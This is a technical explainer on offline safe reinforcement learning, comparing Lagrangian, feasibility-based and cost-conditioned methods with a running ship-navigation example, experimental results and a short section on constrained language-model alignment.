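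In the harder car-racing test, the log held about 1,500 drives, and two constraints limited braking and distance from the centre of the lane to 75 per cent of an unconstrained driver's levels. The mixture broke the braking limit for several rounds, then met both limits while its main objective kept improving. Le and colleagues also trained an ordinary offline learner once with each of the same values of λ. It did well on the main objective but missed the limits.

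The method typically fails when the log has poor coverage. Its guarantee assumes that the log covers everywhere any sequence of policies might lead, and both tests used a short list of discrete actions. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) adapted the method to three simulated robots with continuous joint torques. It diverged on all three, which they attribute to large value errors for actions outside the data.

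### Adding λ to a cautious learner

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier λ to BCQ and BEAR, two offline learners that already restrict how far the policy can move from the logged actions. Both keep that restriction and maximize the reward critic's prediction minus λ times the amount by which the cost critic's prediction exceeds the cost limit.

The limit on average cost can conflict with the limit on how far the policy may move from the log. If half the logged voyages took route A and half took route C, their average cost is 2.5, so a policy that matches the log closely breaks a cost limit of 2. Deleting the voyages on route C would settle the conflict, but it would also delete every example of high reward.

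Xu and colleagues created this situation deliberately by drawing half of each robot's data from a policy that respected a torque limit and half from one that earned more reward but exceeded the limit. BEAR-Lag has one multiplier for cost and another for distance from the data. The multipliers rose in turn, each increasing when its own limit was violated, until the reward had little influence. BCQ-Lag did better, but its learning curves zigzagged for a similar reason.

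### CPQ: treating the unknown as dangerous

Xu and colleagues' own method, CPQ, has no separate limit on distance from the data. It trains the cost critic Q_c to

minimise E[(Q_c(s,a) − target)²] − α E[Q_c(s,a′)]

where a′ stands for actions that the policy proposes but that look unlike anything in the log. A generative model trained on the logged actions makes that judgement. The second term pushes the predicted cost of these actions above the limit, while the ordinary regression error holds the predictions for logged actions in place. The reward critic then learns from the target

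r + γ · 1[Q_c(s′,a′) ≤ κ] · Q_r(s′,a′)

where a′ is now the policy's next action and the bracket equals 1 if its predicted cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. Reward that lies beyond an apparently unsafe action counts for nothing. The policy maximises reward under the same filter, so there is no λ on cost that could fall to zero.

Xu and colleagues first put the inflated cost critic into the usual Lagrangian objective, but it worked poorly, so they used the filter instead. The inflation also raises the predicted costs of logged actions near the edge of the data. This affects the Lagrangian more because it uses the size of every prediction, while the filter depends only on whether each prediction exceeds the limit.

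On the three robots, CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag while staying within the limit. It tends to fail by being too cautious. The generative model sometimes flags an action that is in the log, and the learner then misses the reward that action would have earned. Xu and colleagues observed costs below the limit for this reason, and in later tests with a much tighter limit, CPQ earned almost no reward on two ant-robot tasks. The method also assumes that rewards are never negative. If a ship lost a point for every minute at sea, giving forbidden actions a value of zero would make them look like the best ones available.

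### COptiDICE: reweighting the log

*COptiDICE* avoids a separate cost critic by working with occupancy measures. It starts from the linear programme and adds a penalty for moving away from the data:

maximise Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) − α D(d‖d_D), subject to Σ d(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ κ and the arrival condition

Here d_D is how often each state-action pair appears in the log, and κ is scaled to a cost per step. The learner solves for the ratio w = d/d_D, which compares how often the new policy would visit a pair with how often the pair appears in the log. Once the learner has w, the estimated cost is the average of w × c over the log. A single convex minimisation then gives the policy, critic and λ, whereas the earlier methods solve three optimisation problems at once.

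The plain version still broke its limits because w contains estimation error. The full version replaces the estimated cost with a pessimistic one, which is the highest cost that any reweighting of the logged rows can give while staying within a set distance ε of the log and satisfying the arrival condition. In a test on 10,000 small random problems with a limit of 0.1, the plain version and all three comparison methods exceeded the limit badly when the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11. Only the pessimistic version generally met the limit, and it lost some reward when data were scarce.

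This upper bound protects against an unlucky sample but not against gaps in the data's coverage, because reweighting can only change how much the logged collisions count. If no logged voyage came close to another vessel, the upper bound on cost is zero.

COptiDICE also scales badly. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that w can be zero for every action in a state, which leaves the policy undefined there, and that this happens more in large problems. Newer related methods avoid this by changing how the gradient treats the value of the next state. They earn much more reward on ordinary offline tasks, but adding a cost limit to them fails completely, because the change turns w into π(a|s)/π_β(a|s), which corrects only for actions and no longer reflects how often the policy reaches each state.

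The resulting error can be large. In the ship example, suppose captains cut through the anchorage on 10 per cent of voyages, the new policy does so on 90 per cent, and every ship there incurs the same cost whatever it does next. The action weights average 1 inside the anchorage, so the estimate still reflects the captains' 10 per cent. It is therefore one ninth of the true cost, and λ falls. Kim and colleagues correct this by estimating the missing state ratio separately and multiplying the action weights by it.

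### O3SRL: choosing λ as a bandit problem

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* returns to the game of Le and colleagues and tries to make it cheap and stable. Its method, O3SRL, gives each logged step the reward

r′ = r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ)

and passes the relabelled log to any ordinary offline learner. The term (1 − γ)κ spreads the limit evenly over the discounted steps. A separate algorithm picks the next λ.

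That algorithm has to be *no-regret*, meaning that its regret per round must shrink towards zero. Regret is how much worse its sequence of choices did than the best single λ would have done in hindsight. The optimality result is that after T rounds the average policy and the average λ form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side could gain more than ε by changing. Here ε is the offline learner's error plus the regret per round.

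In this general form the λ step still needs an off-policy estimate of cost in every round. O3SRL avoids a separate evaluation by restricting λ to K fixed values and treating them as the arms of a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which one learns which option is best by trying them one at a time. The bandit algorithm, EXP3, keeps a probability for each λ and updates only the one it has just tried. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the error becomes

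ε = (error of the offline learner) + √(K/T) + 1/K

The last term accounts for the error from using a coarse grid. In the fuller version of the bound it is H/K, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of an episode and K is the number of grid values. The main experiments use five values, so if rewards are at most 1 per step, this term alone is a fifth of the largest possible return. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to expect convergence than as a numerical bound.

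O3SRL assumes that the offline learner's error shrinks with more data, which requires good coverage, and that the learner gives an unbiased estimate of its own policy's value under r′. That estimate has to come from the same log, so a critic that underestimates cost can still push the bandit towards the wrong λ. In route C, with a limit of 2 and two arms, λ = 0 and λ = 5, the true scores are 10 and 10 − 5 × 3 = −5. The bandit moves towards the λ with the lower score, which is 5. If the predicted cost is 1.5, the scores are 10 and 10 − 5 × (−0.5) = 12.5, and the bandit moves towards 0 instead. O3SRL removes the repeated evaluation runs, which saves a lot of computing and eliminates one way for errors to build up, but it still depends on predicted cost.

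The result also depends on λ_max, the largest λ on the grid. The equilibrium condition implies that the average policy's excess cost is at most ε/(λ_max − λ̄), where λ̄ is the average λ, so the bound is too loose to be useful if λ̄ is close to λ_max. For the ship, a maximum of 1 is below the frontier's slope of 1.2, so the learner would take route C on every voyage. In the experiments, O3SRL exceeded the limit on five of eight tasks with a maximum of 2, in the worst case by a factor of 13. With a maximum of 5 or 10, it met the limit on all eight, though 10 often reduced reward.

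The version in the experiments departs from the theory in two further ways. It takes only ten gradient steps per round instead of training to completion, and it returns the last policy instead of the average, because storing every policy would take too much memory. The theorems therefore don't cover the policies behind the following results, which are for simulated robots with a limit of 5. Reward is on the benchmark's normalised scale, and cost is a multiple of the limit:

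| Task | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| CarRun | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| AntRun | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| BallCircle | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| CarCircle | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| DroneCircle | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| AntCircle | 0.48 | 0.00 |

O3SRL was the only method in the comparison to meet the average-cost limit on all eight tasks. On two of those tasks, it had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. It also met a limit of 10 on six of seven further tasks.

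DroneRun's cost of 0.68 is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, the standard deviation can be that large only if two runs had costs close to zero and the third had a cost of about 2. So one of the three policies apparently had a cost of twice the limit, even though the average counts as a success.

The paper also reports a trade-off curve from a single fixed log, by training on DroneCircle with λ held at each of five values. With a limit of 40, the results were:

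| Setting | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest λ | 0.90 | 2.27 |
| Second | 0.87 | 2.21 |
| Third | 0.82 | 1.88 |
| Fourth | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Highest λ | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| O3SRL | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Between the third and fourth fixed values of λ, the cost falls from nearly twice the limit to almost zero, much as the ship switches from C to A at λ = 1.2. Changing λ during training let O3SRL reach a cost between these two and use most of the limit. With a limit of 5, changing λ had almost no benefit, because the fourth fixed value already earned a reward of 0.47 with zero cost, compared with 0.49 for O3SRL. However, an engineer without a simulator would not have known which fixed value to pick.

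### Diffusion regularisation: switching between two gradients

Guo and colleagues drop λ from the main version of their method, DRCORL, and switch between objectives instead. They first train a diffusion model to imitate the logged actions. Diffusion models turn random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. They can represent a log that mixes several styles of behaviour, but they are slow to run. DRCORL therefore trains a much simpler policy and uses the diffusion model only to penalise that policy for straying from the data.

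Each update depends on where the estimated cost lies relative to the limit:

- If it is below κ − h⁻, the policy follows the gradient that raises reward.
- If it is above κ + h⁺, the policy follows the gradient that lowers cost.
- In between, it follows a combination of the two.

The margins h⁻ and h⁺ start at 20 per cent of the limit and shrink to zero. In the middle zone, the method averages the reward and cost gradients if they are less than 90 degrees apart. Otherwise it first removes from each gradient the part that works against the other. For example, a reward gradient of (1, 0) and a cost gradient of (−0.5, 1) are more than 90 degrees apart. The corrected gradients are (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.4, 0.7), improves both objectives for a small enough step.

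The method chooses the zone using a deliberately high estimate of cost, the mean of four critics' predictions plus twice their standard deviation. If the four predict 6, 7, 8 and 9 and the limit is 10, the mean of 7.5 would put the policy in the reward-only zone, but the higher estimate of about 9.7 puts it in the middle zone. The added margin helps when the predictions differ. However, all four critics are trained on the same log, so their predictions may be similar and all too low, in which case the policy keeps following the reward gradient.

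Guo and colleagues tested four simulated robots with a limit of 10:

| Task | Reward | Cost, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Walker | 0.74 | 0.30 |

None of the six comparison methods, including BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE, met the cost limit on all four tasks. On the walker, though, BCQ-Lag had a higher reward (0.80) and a lower cost (0.07) than the method being evaluated. Results from four tasks without margins of error are weak evidence, especially for the two robots with costs near the limit.

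The convergence proof gives the method only limited support. It assumes finitely many states and actions and omits the penalty for straying from the data, which gives the method its name. It also applies to a weighted mixture of the policies from training, excluding those from rounds above the upper margin, whereas an engineer would normally deploy a single policy.

### Language models under a limit on predicted harm

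The same structure appears in the tuning of language models. The state is a user's prompt, the action is the whole response, and the episode ends after one step. Developers collect a fixed set of human judgements about which responses are more helpful and which are more harmful, then fit a reward model and a cost model to them. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) sets out the objective of an early method, Safe-RLHF:

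maximise E[R(x,y)] subject to E[C(x,y)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and d is an adjustable offset. A Lagrange multiplier rises and falls during training as before. Safe-RLHF draws new responses from the model as it trains, so only the human judgements are fixed.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The method starts from a model already tuned with λ at 2, then lets λ adapt for 20 training steps. λ first rises because the predicted cost is above the limit, then falls once the cost drops below it. When the training is repeated with different limits, looser limits give more helpful but less harmless responses. The final limit, 1.495, was chosen because it gave a good balance, so it works more as a tuning setting than as a requirement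 set in advance.

One can also apply λ without retraining. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) generates several responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest r − λc. It plots average helpfulness and harm against λ for Llama and Qwen models. Average harm exceeds the limit when λ is below a critical value, while raising λ above that value reduces helpfulness even though harm is already within the limit. The method therefore calibrates λ to the critical value.

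In all three cases, the cost is a model's prediction of harm, so picking the best-scoring of several responses also favours those whose harm the model underestimates. If harmless responses can have negative costs, they can also offset harmful ones in an average over prompts. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is very harmful.

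### What an average-cost limit promises

If a policy's true average cost is at most κ and costs are never negative, at most a fraction κ/k of episodes cost k or more. With a limit of 5, at most half of episodes cost 10 or more, and at most one in 20 cost 100 or more. A limit on average cost therefore protects against frequent disasters, while letting the learner accept violations where they add the most reward. It suits costs that add up, such as wear on a motor.

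A limit on average cost doesn't protect any particular episode. O3SRL's cost of 0.23 on DroneCircle counts as safe under the benchmark's rule, but if each violation has a cost of 1, that result means an average of more than one violation per episode.

The limit also applies to the true average cost, but training controls only an estimate of it. Running the finished policy in a simulator is a better check, but a short run can easily miss rare violations. O3SRL's reported cost on AntCircle was 0.00, based on 20 test episodes per trained policy. A policy that commits a violation in 14 per cent of its episodes would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 without one.

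## How do methods that forbid every violation work?

A learner that must avoid every violation has to identify which states are feasible. Predicted total cost is a poor test of this because a learned critic rarely outputs exactly zero. *Reachability analysis*, a method from control theory, instead tests a state by the worst single moment on the best available path from it.

### Scoring a state by its worst future moment

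The starting point is a violation score h(s), which is positive if state s violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. For the 555-metre rule, h could be 555 minus the distance in metres to the nearest vessel, so a distance of 600 metres gives −45 and a distance of 500 metres gives 55. The *feasibility score* is then

V_h(s) = the minimum, over all policies, of the highest h on the path from s

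If some path keeps the ship at least 600 metres from every other vessel, the state scores at most −45 and is feasible. If every path brings the ship within 500 metres of another vessel, the state scores at least 55 and is infeasible. A feasible state can score well below zero, so a small error in the critic usually leaves the sign unchanged.

Suppose a ship reaches a fork. It can go round the anchorage to its berth, or it can enter a narrow channel where it has no room to turn or stop and will hit an anchored vessel one step later. Let h be 25 for the collision and −1 for every other state. Zheng and colleagues use these two values because the DSRL data record costs but not how close each state came to a violation. One can compute the feasibility scores by starting with V_h = h and repeating two steps:

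Q_h(s,a) = max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

V_h(s) = the lowest Q_h(s,a) over all actions a

Here s′ is the next state, and Q_h(s,a) is the score of taking action a first and behaving as safely as possible afterwards.

| State or action | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Berth | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Channel | −1 | 25 | 25 |
| Fork, entering the channel | | −1 | 25 |
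| Fork, going round | | −1 | −1 |
| Fork, best action | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Being in the channel violates no constraint, but after one round it scores 25 because the ship can't leave without a collision. After two rounds, entering the channel also scores 25. The fork remains feasible as long as the ship goes around the channel.

### From scores to a policy

FISOR, from Zheng and colleagues, learns these scores from a log. It first trains its feasibility and reward critics only on logged actions, without using the policy, and then uses them to train the policy. An error in the policy therefore can't affect the critics, whereas it can when a method trains the policy, the critics and λ together.

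The feasibility critic learns from the target

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

which is a discounted version of the rule used for the fork. Discounting ensures that repeated updates settle on a single answer, but it also weakens distant dangers. With γ at 0.99, the channel scores −0.01 + 0.99 × 25 = 24.74. More generally, an unavoidable collision n steps ahead gives a score of −1 + 26γⁿ, which turns negative once n reaches 325. This is probably harmless for ships, which can usually avoid something 325 steps away.

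Taking the minimum score over all possible actions would favour actions whose danger the critic underestimates, so FISOR fits V_h(s) to the scores of logged actions only. It uses an asymmetric squared error, in which scores below V_h count nine times as much as scores above it. This pulls V_h towards the scores of the safest logged actions.

The result is still some way from a true minimum. If half the captains at the fork went round (score −1) and half entered the channel (score 25), the fitted value would be 1.6, because 0.9 × (1.6 + 1) = 0.1 × (25 − 1.6). FISOR would therefore label the fork infeasible, although half the logged actions there are safe. Without discounting, it would label the fork feasible only if at least 74 per cent of captains went round. Weighting low scores 99 times as much as high ones would lower that threshold to 20 per cent, but the estimate would then depend on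 fewer examples.

The policy has a different objective in each kind of state. In feasible states, it maximises reward using only actions with Q_h ≤ 0. In infeasible states, where some violation is unavoidable, it ignores reward and minimises the worst future violation. Both objectives also limit the distance from the behaviour policy π_β, and the solution has a simple form:

π(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) · w(s,a)

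| State | Weight w(s,a) |
|---|---|
| Feasible | exp(3A_r) if Q_h ≤ 0, otherwise 0 |
| Infeasible | exp(−5A_h) |

A_r is the action's *advantage*, its predicted reward return minus the state's reward value. A_h is the same difference for feasibility scores. The reward critic uses the asymmetric error in the opposite direction, so its value estimates are weighted towards the best logged actions.

Suppose the log contains three equally common actions in a feasible state. Their reward advantages are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, and the third has a feasibility score of 25. The weights are 1.82, 0.74 and 0, so the policy takes the first action 71 per cent of the time, the second 29 per cent and the third never. The policy thus imitates the log but gives more weight to good actions and none to dangerous ones.

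Weighting also limits the harm from wrongly labelling the fork infeasible. Going round still gets a very large weight and entering the channel gets almost none, so the ship goes round. The mistake would matter if there were several safe routes, because the policy would no longer choose among them by reward.

FISOR trains a diffusion model as its policy, using the weighted imitation. When the policy runs, it generates 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest feasibility score, which gives up some reward for extra caution.

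### Which parts of FISOR matter

When Zheng and colleagues replaced the feasibility critic with an ordinary cost critic, the largest of the eight losses in reward was on CarRun, a task in which a simulated car earns reward for driving fast. Normalised reward fell from 0.73 to −0.33, lower than in any logged episode, since the worst of those scores 0. Cost fell from 0.14 of the limit to zero. On DroneRun, reward fell from 0.30 to −0.11, while cost rose from 0.55 to 5.12 times the limit.

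Replacing the diffusion model with a Gaussian policy, which spreads its actions around a single average, raised cost in all six tasks tested and pushed five of them over the average-cost limit. A likely reason is that the log mixes several ways of acting. For example, if half the logged cars pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average action is to drive straight at the obstacle.

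Another comparison suggests that reachability scores are not enough on their own. Zheng and colleagues added them to an ordinary offline learner that trained its policy, critics and a Lagrange multiplier together. This learner's average cost was 1.8 to 4.2 times the limit on the six car-navigation tasks, while FISOR stayed within the limit on all six. The two methods differ in several other ways, including the type of policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate training.

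### Copying good actions or moving towards better ones

Weighted imitation weights each action by an exponential of its estimated advantage, which magnifies the critic's errors. FISOR multiplies the reward advantage by 3 before taking the exponential, so overestimating an action's reward advantage by 0.5 multiplies its weight by about 4.5, and overestimating it by 1 multiplies the weight by about 20. A few overestimated actions can then dominate training.

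Keswani and colleagues calculate the size of this effect for normally distributed errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the weight is about 2.9 times its mean. If the errors double, the ratio rises to about 90. Their method, FOCAL, uses the slope of the critic instead. They prove an upper bound on the standard deviation of each FOCAL policy update, and this bound only doubles when the errors double.

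These figures make the comparison look more one-sided than it is. The theorem covers weights without a maximum, while FISOR caps its weights at 100 in feasible states and 150 in infeasible ones. A cap limits the variation, but it also gives the same weight to actions with different scores. With a factor of 5, every action that scores at least about 1 point below V_h(s) reaches the cap, although the scores range over 26 points. The bound for FOCAL also includes a factor that depends on the policy network and may be large.

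FOCAL keeps FISOR's feasibility critic but trains a *conditional variational autoencoder*. This network compresses each logged action into a short code and learns to reconstruct the action from the code and the state. For a logged action a and its reconstruction â, the main part of the loss is:

| State | Loss to minimise |
|---|---|
| Feasible | ‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s,â) |
| Infeasible | ‖a − â‖² + λ_h Q_h(s,â) |

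The first term keeps the new action near the logged one. The second moves it in the direction the relevant critic predicts will improve it. Here λ_r and λ_h are step sizes, not penalty weights on cost. FOCAL can therefore produce actions slightly better than any in the log, while weighted imitation is less suited to this.

Moving an action towards higher reward could also make it infeasible. Keswani and colleagues limit how far the action's feasibility score can rise, but the limit is above zero, so the action can still leave the feasible region. FOCAL makes a final check when the policy runs. It generates 16 candidate actions, discards those with a positive feasibility score and takes the one with the highest predicted reward from the rest. If none remains, it takes the candidate with the lowest feasibility score. It also draws less varied candidates as the state's feasibility score approaches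 zero.

Training ignores logged actions that score as safe in states that score as infeasible. Keswani and colleagues treat such cases as a sign of approximation error, but the fork shows that the asymmetric regression can produce them without error. On the one task where Keswani and colleagues measured these cases, the cases made up less than 5 per cent of the data, and including them in training made little difference.

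To test FOCAL's main idea, Keswani and colleagues replaced its slope-based terms with capped exponential weights and left the rest unchanged. On both tasks they tried, the weighted version's cost varied more and exceeded the limit at several points during training, while the original's stayed below it. This supports the theory, although two tasks with three training runs each are a small sample. FOCAL is also faster than FISOR because it generates each action in a single pass. It took 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, while FISOR took about 18.

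### Counting only the reward that is safe to collect

Another weakness of FISOR and FOCAL is that their reward critics learn without the constraint, so an action's estimated value can include reward that the policy will never be allowed to collect.

Suppose a ship can head east or west. To the east, a fast route earns 10 but ends in a collision, and a safe detour earns 2. To the west, the only route is safe and earns 5. Both first moves are feasible. With good coverage, the reward critic assigns 10 to east and 5 to west, so the ship heads east. The feasibility critic then rules out the fast route, so the ship earns 2, although it could have earned 5 without a violation by heading west.

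Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, address this by asking whether a given reward target z is achievable without any violation. In their notation a positive safety margin means safe, the reverse of h. They define

V̂(s,z) = the maximum, over all policies, of min{reward return − z, worst future safety margin}

This is zero or more only if a single policy both reaches the target and stays safe. With their margins of 25 for a safe step and −1 for a violation, and ignoring discounting, a target of 5 gives:

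| Route | Reward − 5 | Worst margin | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, fast | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| East, detour | −3 | 25 | −3 |
| West | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Only the western route reaches zero, and no route reaches zero for a higher target. The best reward without a violation is therefore 5, so the ship should head west. After each step with reward r, the target changes from z to (z − r)/γ.

The learner trains one critic for all values of z, then searches in each state for the highest z that the critic scores at zero or above. In practice the critic tends to ignore z and learn only whether the state is safe, so Tayal and colleagues add a penalty whenever its output, V̂(s,z), exceeds either the highest possible reward minus z or the best possible safety margin. The policy comes from *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion that learns to turn random noise into realistic actions. A second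 network learns to do this in one step while favouring actions with high values of V̂.

EpiFlow discounts a safety margin n steps ahead by multiplying it by γⁿ, which shrinks the margin but preserves its sign. With γ at 0.99, a margin of 25 shrinks to about 0.001 after 1,000 steps. Over an endless safe future, the worst discounted margin is therefore zero, so the exact score of a perfectly safe state can't be above zero. Small errors in the critic can then decide whether the state counts as safe, which is the problem feasibility scores were meant to remove. FISOR avoids this problem because the term (1 − γ)h(s) keeps the scores of permanently safe states at −1.

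EpiFlow nevertheless performs well in simulation. In a boat task with a current and two obstacles, its normalised reward was 0.82 with no violations, while FISOR's was 0.73 with an average cost of 0.86 of the limit. On the half-cheetah, a running robot with a speed limit, neither method had any violations, and the reward was 0.93 for EpiFlow and 0.77 for FISOR. However, Zheng and colleagues reported 0.89 for FISOR on that task and 0.89 on the ant, where EpiFlow's reward was 0.81. The tests used different starting states, so EpiFlow's advantage on these two robots is uncertain. Tayal and colleagues attribute EpiFlow's few violations on other tasks to sparse data near the boundary of the safe region, where critic errors can make the reward target slightly too high.

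### Safety first, within an allowance

LexiSafe gives safety priority during training, but it still allows violations as long as expected cost stays within the limit κ. Yang and colleagues first train the policy to imitate logged actions with low predicted cost, then to imitate those with high predicted reward. Both phases change the same network, so the second could undo what the policy learned in the first. To prevent this, the second phase also penalises cost, using a multiplier λ that should rise when the policy's expected cost exceeds κ.

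LexiSafe's weak point is its estimate of the policy's cost. The single-cost version uses random batches of the log, and the multi-cost version averages the predictions of critics trained only on logged actions. Neither estimate changes with the current policy, so λ doesn't reliably reflect whether that policy is within the limit.

Yang and colleagues prove that the policy from the first phase has an expected cost of at most κ plus an error term. Making that error smaller than ε takes a number of logged steps proportional to

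c_max² C d L / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

where c_max is the largest cost per step, C measures how poorly the log covers the policies considered, d is the number of network parameters and L is the number of layers. With their discount factor of 0.995, perfect coverage, 10,000 parameters, two layers, and c_max and ε both at 1, this comes to about 32 trillion steps before constants and logarithms. The formula is therefore useful for showing how the requirement grows, but not for deciding how much data to collect.

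The theorems also do not show that the final policy satisfies both the cost bound and the reward bound, because the cost bound applies to the policy from the first phase and the reward bound applies to the policy from the second.

When there are several kinds of cost, putting objectives in order can meet the cost limits more reliably than weighting them. In a driving simulator, Yang and colleagues trained one policy to reduce crashes first, then speeding, and then to increase reward, and trained another with speeding before crashes. Both orders brought the two average costs within their limits before reward improved. A learner that subtracted a weighted sum of costs from the reward did not reliably meet the limits with crash weights ranging from 10 to 5,000.

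Brahmanage and Kumar extend reachability to limits above zero by adding the remaining cost budget to the state. Suppose a ship has a budget of 3 left. An action with a cost of 1 leaves 2, so it is feasible only if the lowest-cost route from the next state costs at most 2. The same position can therefore be feasible early in a voyage and infeasible later, after the ship has used up its budget. If costs are discounted, the method also divides the remaining budget by γ after each step.

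A budget suits the Singapore Strait task better than a ban because captains regularly break the 555-metre rule in heavy traffic. A budget of zero would be a hard constraint, but the learner would again need a predicted cost of exactly zero.

### Learning from a log without violations

A log without violations causes the same problem for a feasibility critic as for a cost critic. Because h is −1 in every row, the critic can label every state and action feasible, and only staying close to the data keeps the learner from violating the constraint.

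Keswani and colleagues came near this situation by keeping only the fifth of trajectories with the lowest cost in three running tasks. FOCAL had no violations in any of them, but its reward suffered in two:

| Task | Reward, full log | Reward, lowest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Hopper | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The retained trajectories still had average costs between 10 and 19, so the critic had plenty of violations to learn from. Fewer than 3 per cent of the original trajectories had no cost, which Keswani and colleagues considered too few for training. The experiment therefore shows what happens when violations are less common, but not when they are absent.

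For the harder case, Xue and colleagues combine their separate description of the constraint with a learned model of the system. If operators stopped a robot just before an obstacle, the model could predict the collision that would have followed, giving the critic an example of danger without a real crash. But the model must predict beyond the recorded states, where it has the least data to learn from.

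### How hard is the constraint?

Methods such as FISOR and FOCAL aim to prevent every violation, but their critics can rate an action as safe even if it sometimes causes one. This happens because the methods train Q_h with a squared error, and predicting the average of the targets minimises that error.

Suppose an action leads to an immediate violation 3 per cent of the time and to a permanently safe state otherwise. With scores of 25 and −1, the average score of the next state is

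0.03 × 25 + 0.97 × (−1) = −0.22

With γ at 0.99, the full update gives −0.01 + 0.99 × (−0.22), or about −0.23. The score is negative, so the critic labels this action feasible. A hard constraint would forbid the action, because the worst possible outcome has a score of 25.

Without discounting, an action that leads to a violation with probability p has an average score of 26p − 1, so any action with a risk of up to 1/26, or about 3.8 per cent, passes the critic. That threshold follows from the value 25, which Zheng and colleagues chose because training worked best when the average prediction was near zero, not to reflect an acceptable level of risk.

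These risks can also add up. Q_h is calculated as if the policy will behave as safely as possible after the current action, but the policy may take another 3 per cent risk at the next step. After ten such actions, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent, even though every action passed the critic's check. FOCAL is more exposed to this than FISOR because it takes the passing candidate with the highest predicted reward, while FISOR takes the one with the lowest feasibility score.

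Raising the violation score would make the test stricter. A score of 999 would lower the threshold to 0.1 per cent. But the asymmetric regression would then label a state feasible only if about 99 per cent of its logged actions were safe, up from 74 per cent, so the policy could lose a lot of reward.

Deterministic dynamics would remove this averaging problem, because each action in a given state would lead to only one next state. If that next state led unavoidably to a violation, an exact critic without discounting would give the action a score of 25. A policy that started in a feasible state and took only actions with Q_h ≤ 0 would then never violate the constraint. This holds only if the state includes everything that affects the outcome. If it omits another captain's intention to turn, the same recorded state and action can lead to different results, and the critic will average them.

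When outcomes are random, a critic that predicts the average perfectly still gives −0.23, and more data only make that figure more precise. A critic that gave the worst possible outcome would correctly forbid the action, but the log may not contain that outcome. If an action carries a 3 per cent risk of a violation, there is a 54 per cent chance that 20 examples of it include none. In continuous problems, the log typically contains only one example of any exact state and action. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that such a log cannot identify the worst case, and their method assumes deterministic dynamics.

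These methods also still incur violations in tests. On CarPush2, a task in which a simulated car pushes an object while avoiding hazards, FISOR's cost was 0.89 times a limit of 10, or about 8.9 per episode. Keswani and colleagues checked FOCAL's critic on three tasks where violations occurred. The critic had labelled as feasible between 12.5 and 25.7 per cent of the actions chosen at or before a violation in the same episode. Some of those violations may have resulted from later actions, so the figures do not measure the critic's error alone. Keswani and colleagues conclude that FOCAL does not guarantee safety at every state.

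## Can one trained policy be set to different safety limits?

Most methods that use a cost limit fix it before training. If a port lowers its limit from ten close approaches per voyage to five, engineers have to train a new policy. Liu and colleagues explain that engineers using a method with a Lagrange multiplier λ can't simply change the limit κ partway through training, because λ may become unstable and training may diverge.

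A single training run takes fairly little compute. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports about two hours per task on one consumer graphics card. But at that rate, tracing a frontier at 25 limits with three runs each would take 150 hours and leave 75 policies to check. Retraining is also too slow if the limit changes from one day to the next. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a crop-spraying drone whose limit is the power left in its battery.

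The alternative is to train one policy, π(a|s,κ), that takes the safety limit κ as an input. Varying κ from the lowest logged cost to the highest would trace the whole frontier. Liu and colleagues want such a policy to achieve at least as much reward as the dataset frontier at every limit.

### Requesting a reward and a cost

Liu and colleagues' constrained decision transformer learns to predict actions from the last ten steps. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each step has four entries: the reward still to earn, the cost still allowed, the state and the action. During training, the first two entries are the reward and cost that the logged trajectory went on to accumulate. The network therefore learns which actions came before which outcomes, without needing a critic or a λ on cost.

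The user chooses the two starting targets, and the program subtracts each step's reward and cost from them as the policy runs. If the user requests a reward of 80 and a cost of 10, and the first step earns 2 and costs 1, the targets become 78 and 9. This works only if the system can measure reward and cost immediately. If the ship exceeds its cost limit, the cost target falls below zero, and the network has to extrapolate because no logged trajectory has a negative future cost.

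The two targets can also conflict. In the six-trajectory log used earlier, the highest reward at a cost of 10 or less is 60. Suppose a user requests a reward of 85 and a cost of 10. Trajectory 3 (reward 60, cost 9) meets only the cost target, and trajectory 5 (reward 85, cost 14) meets only the reward target. Nothing in ordinary training steers the network toward trajectory 3 over trajectory 5.

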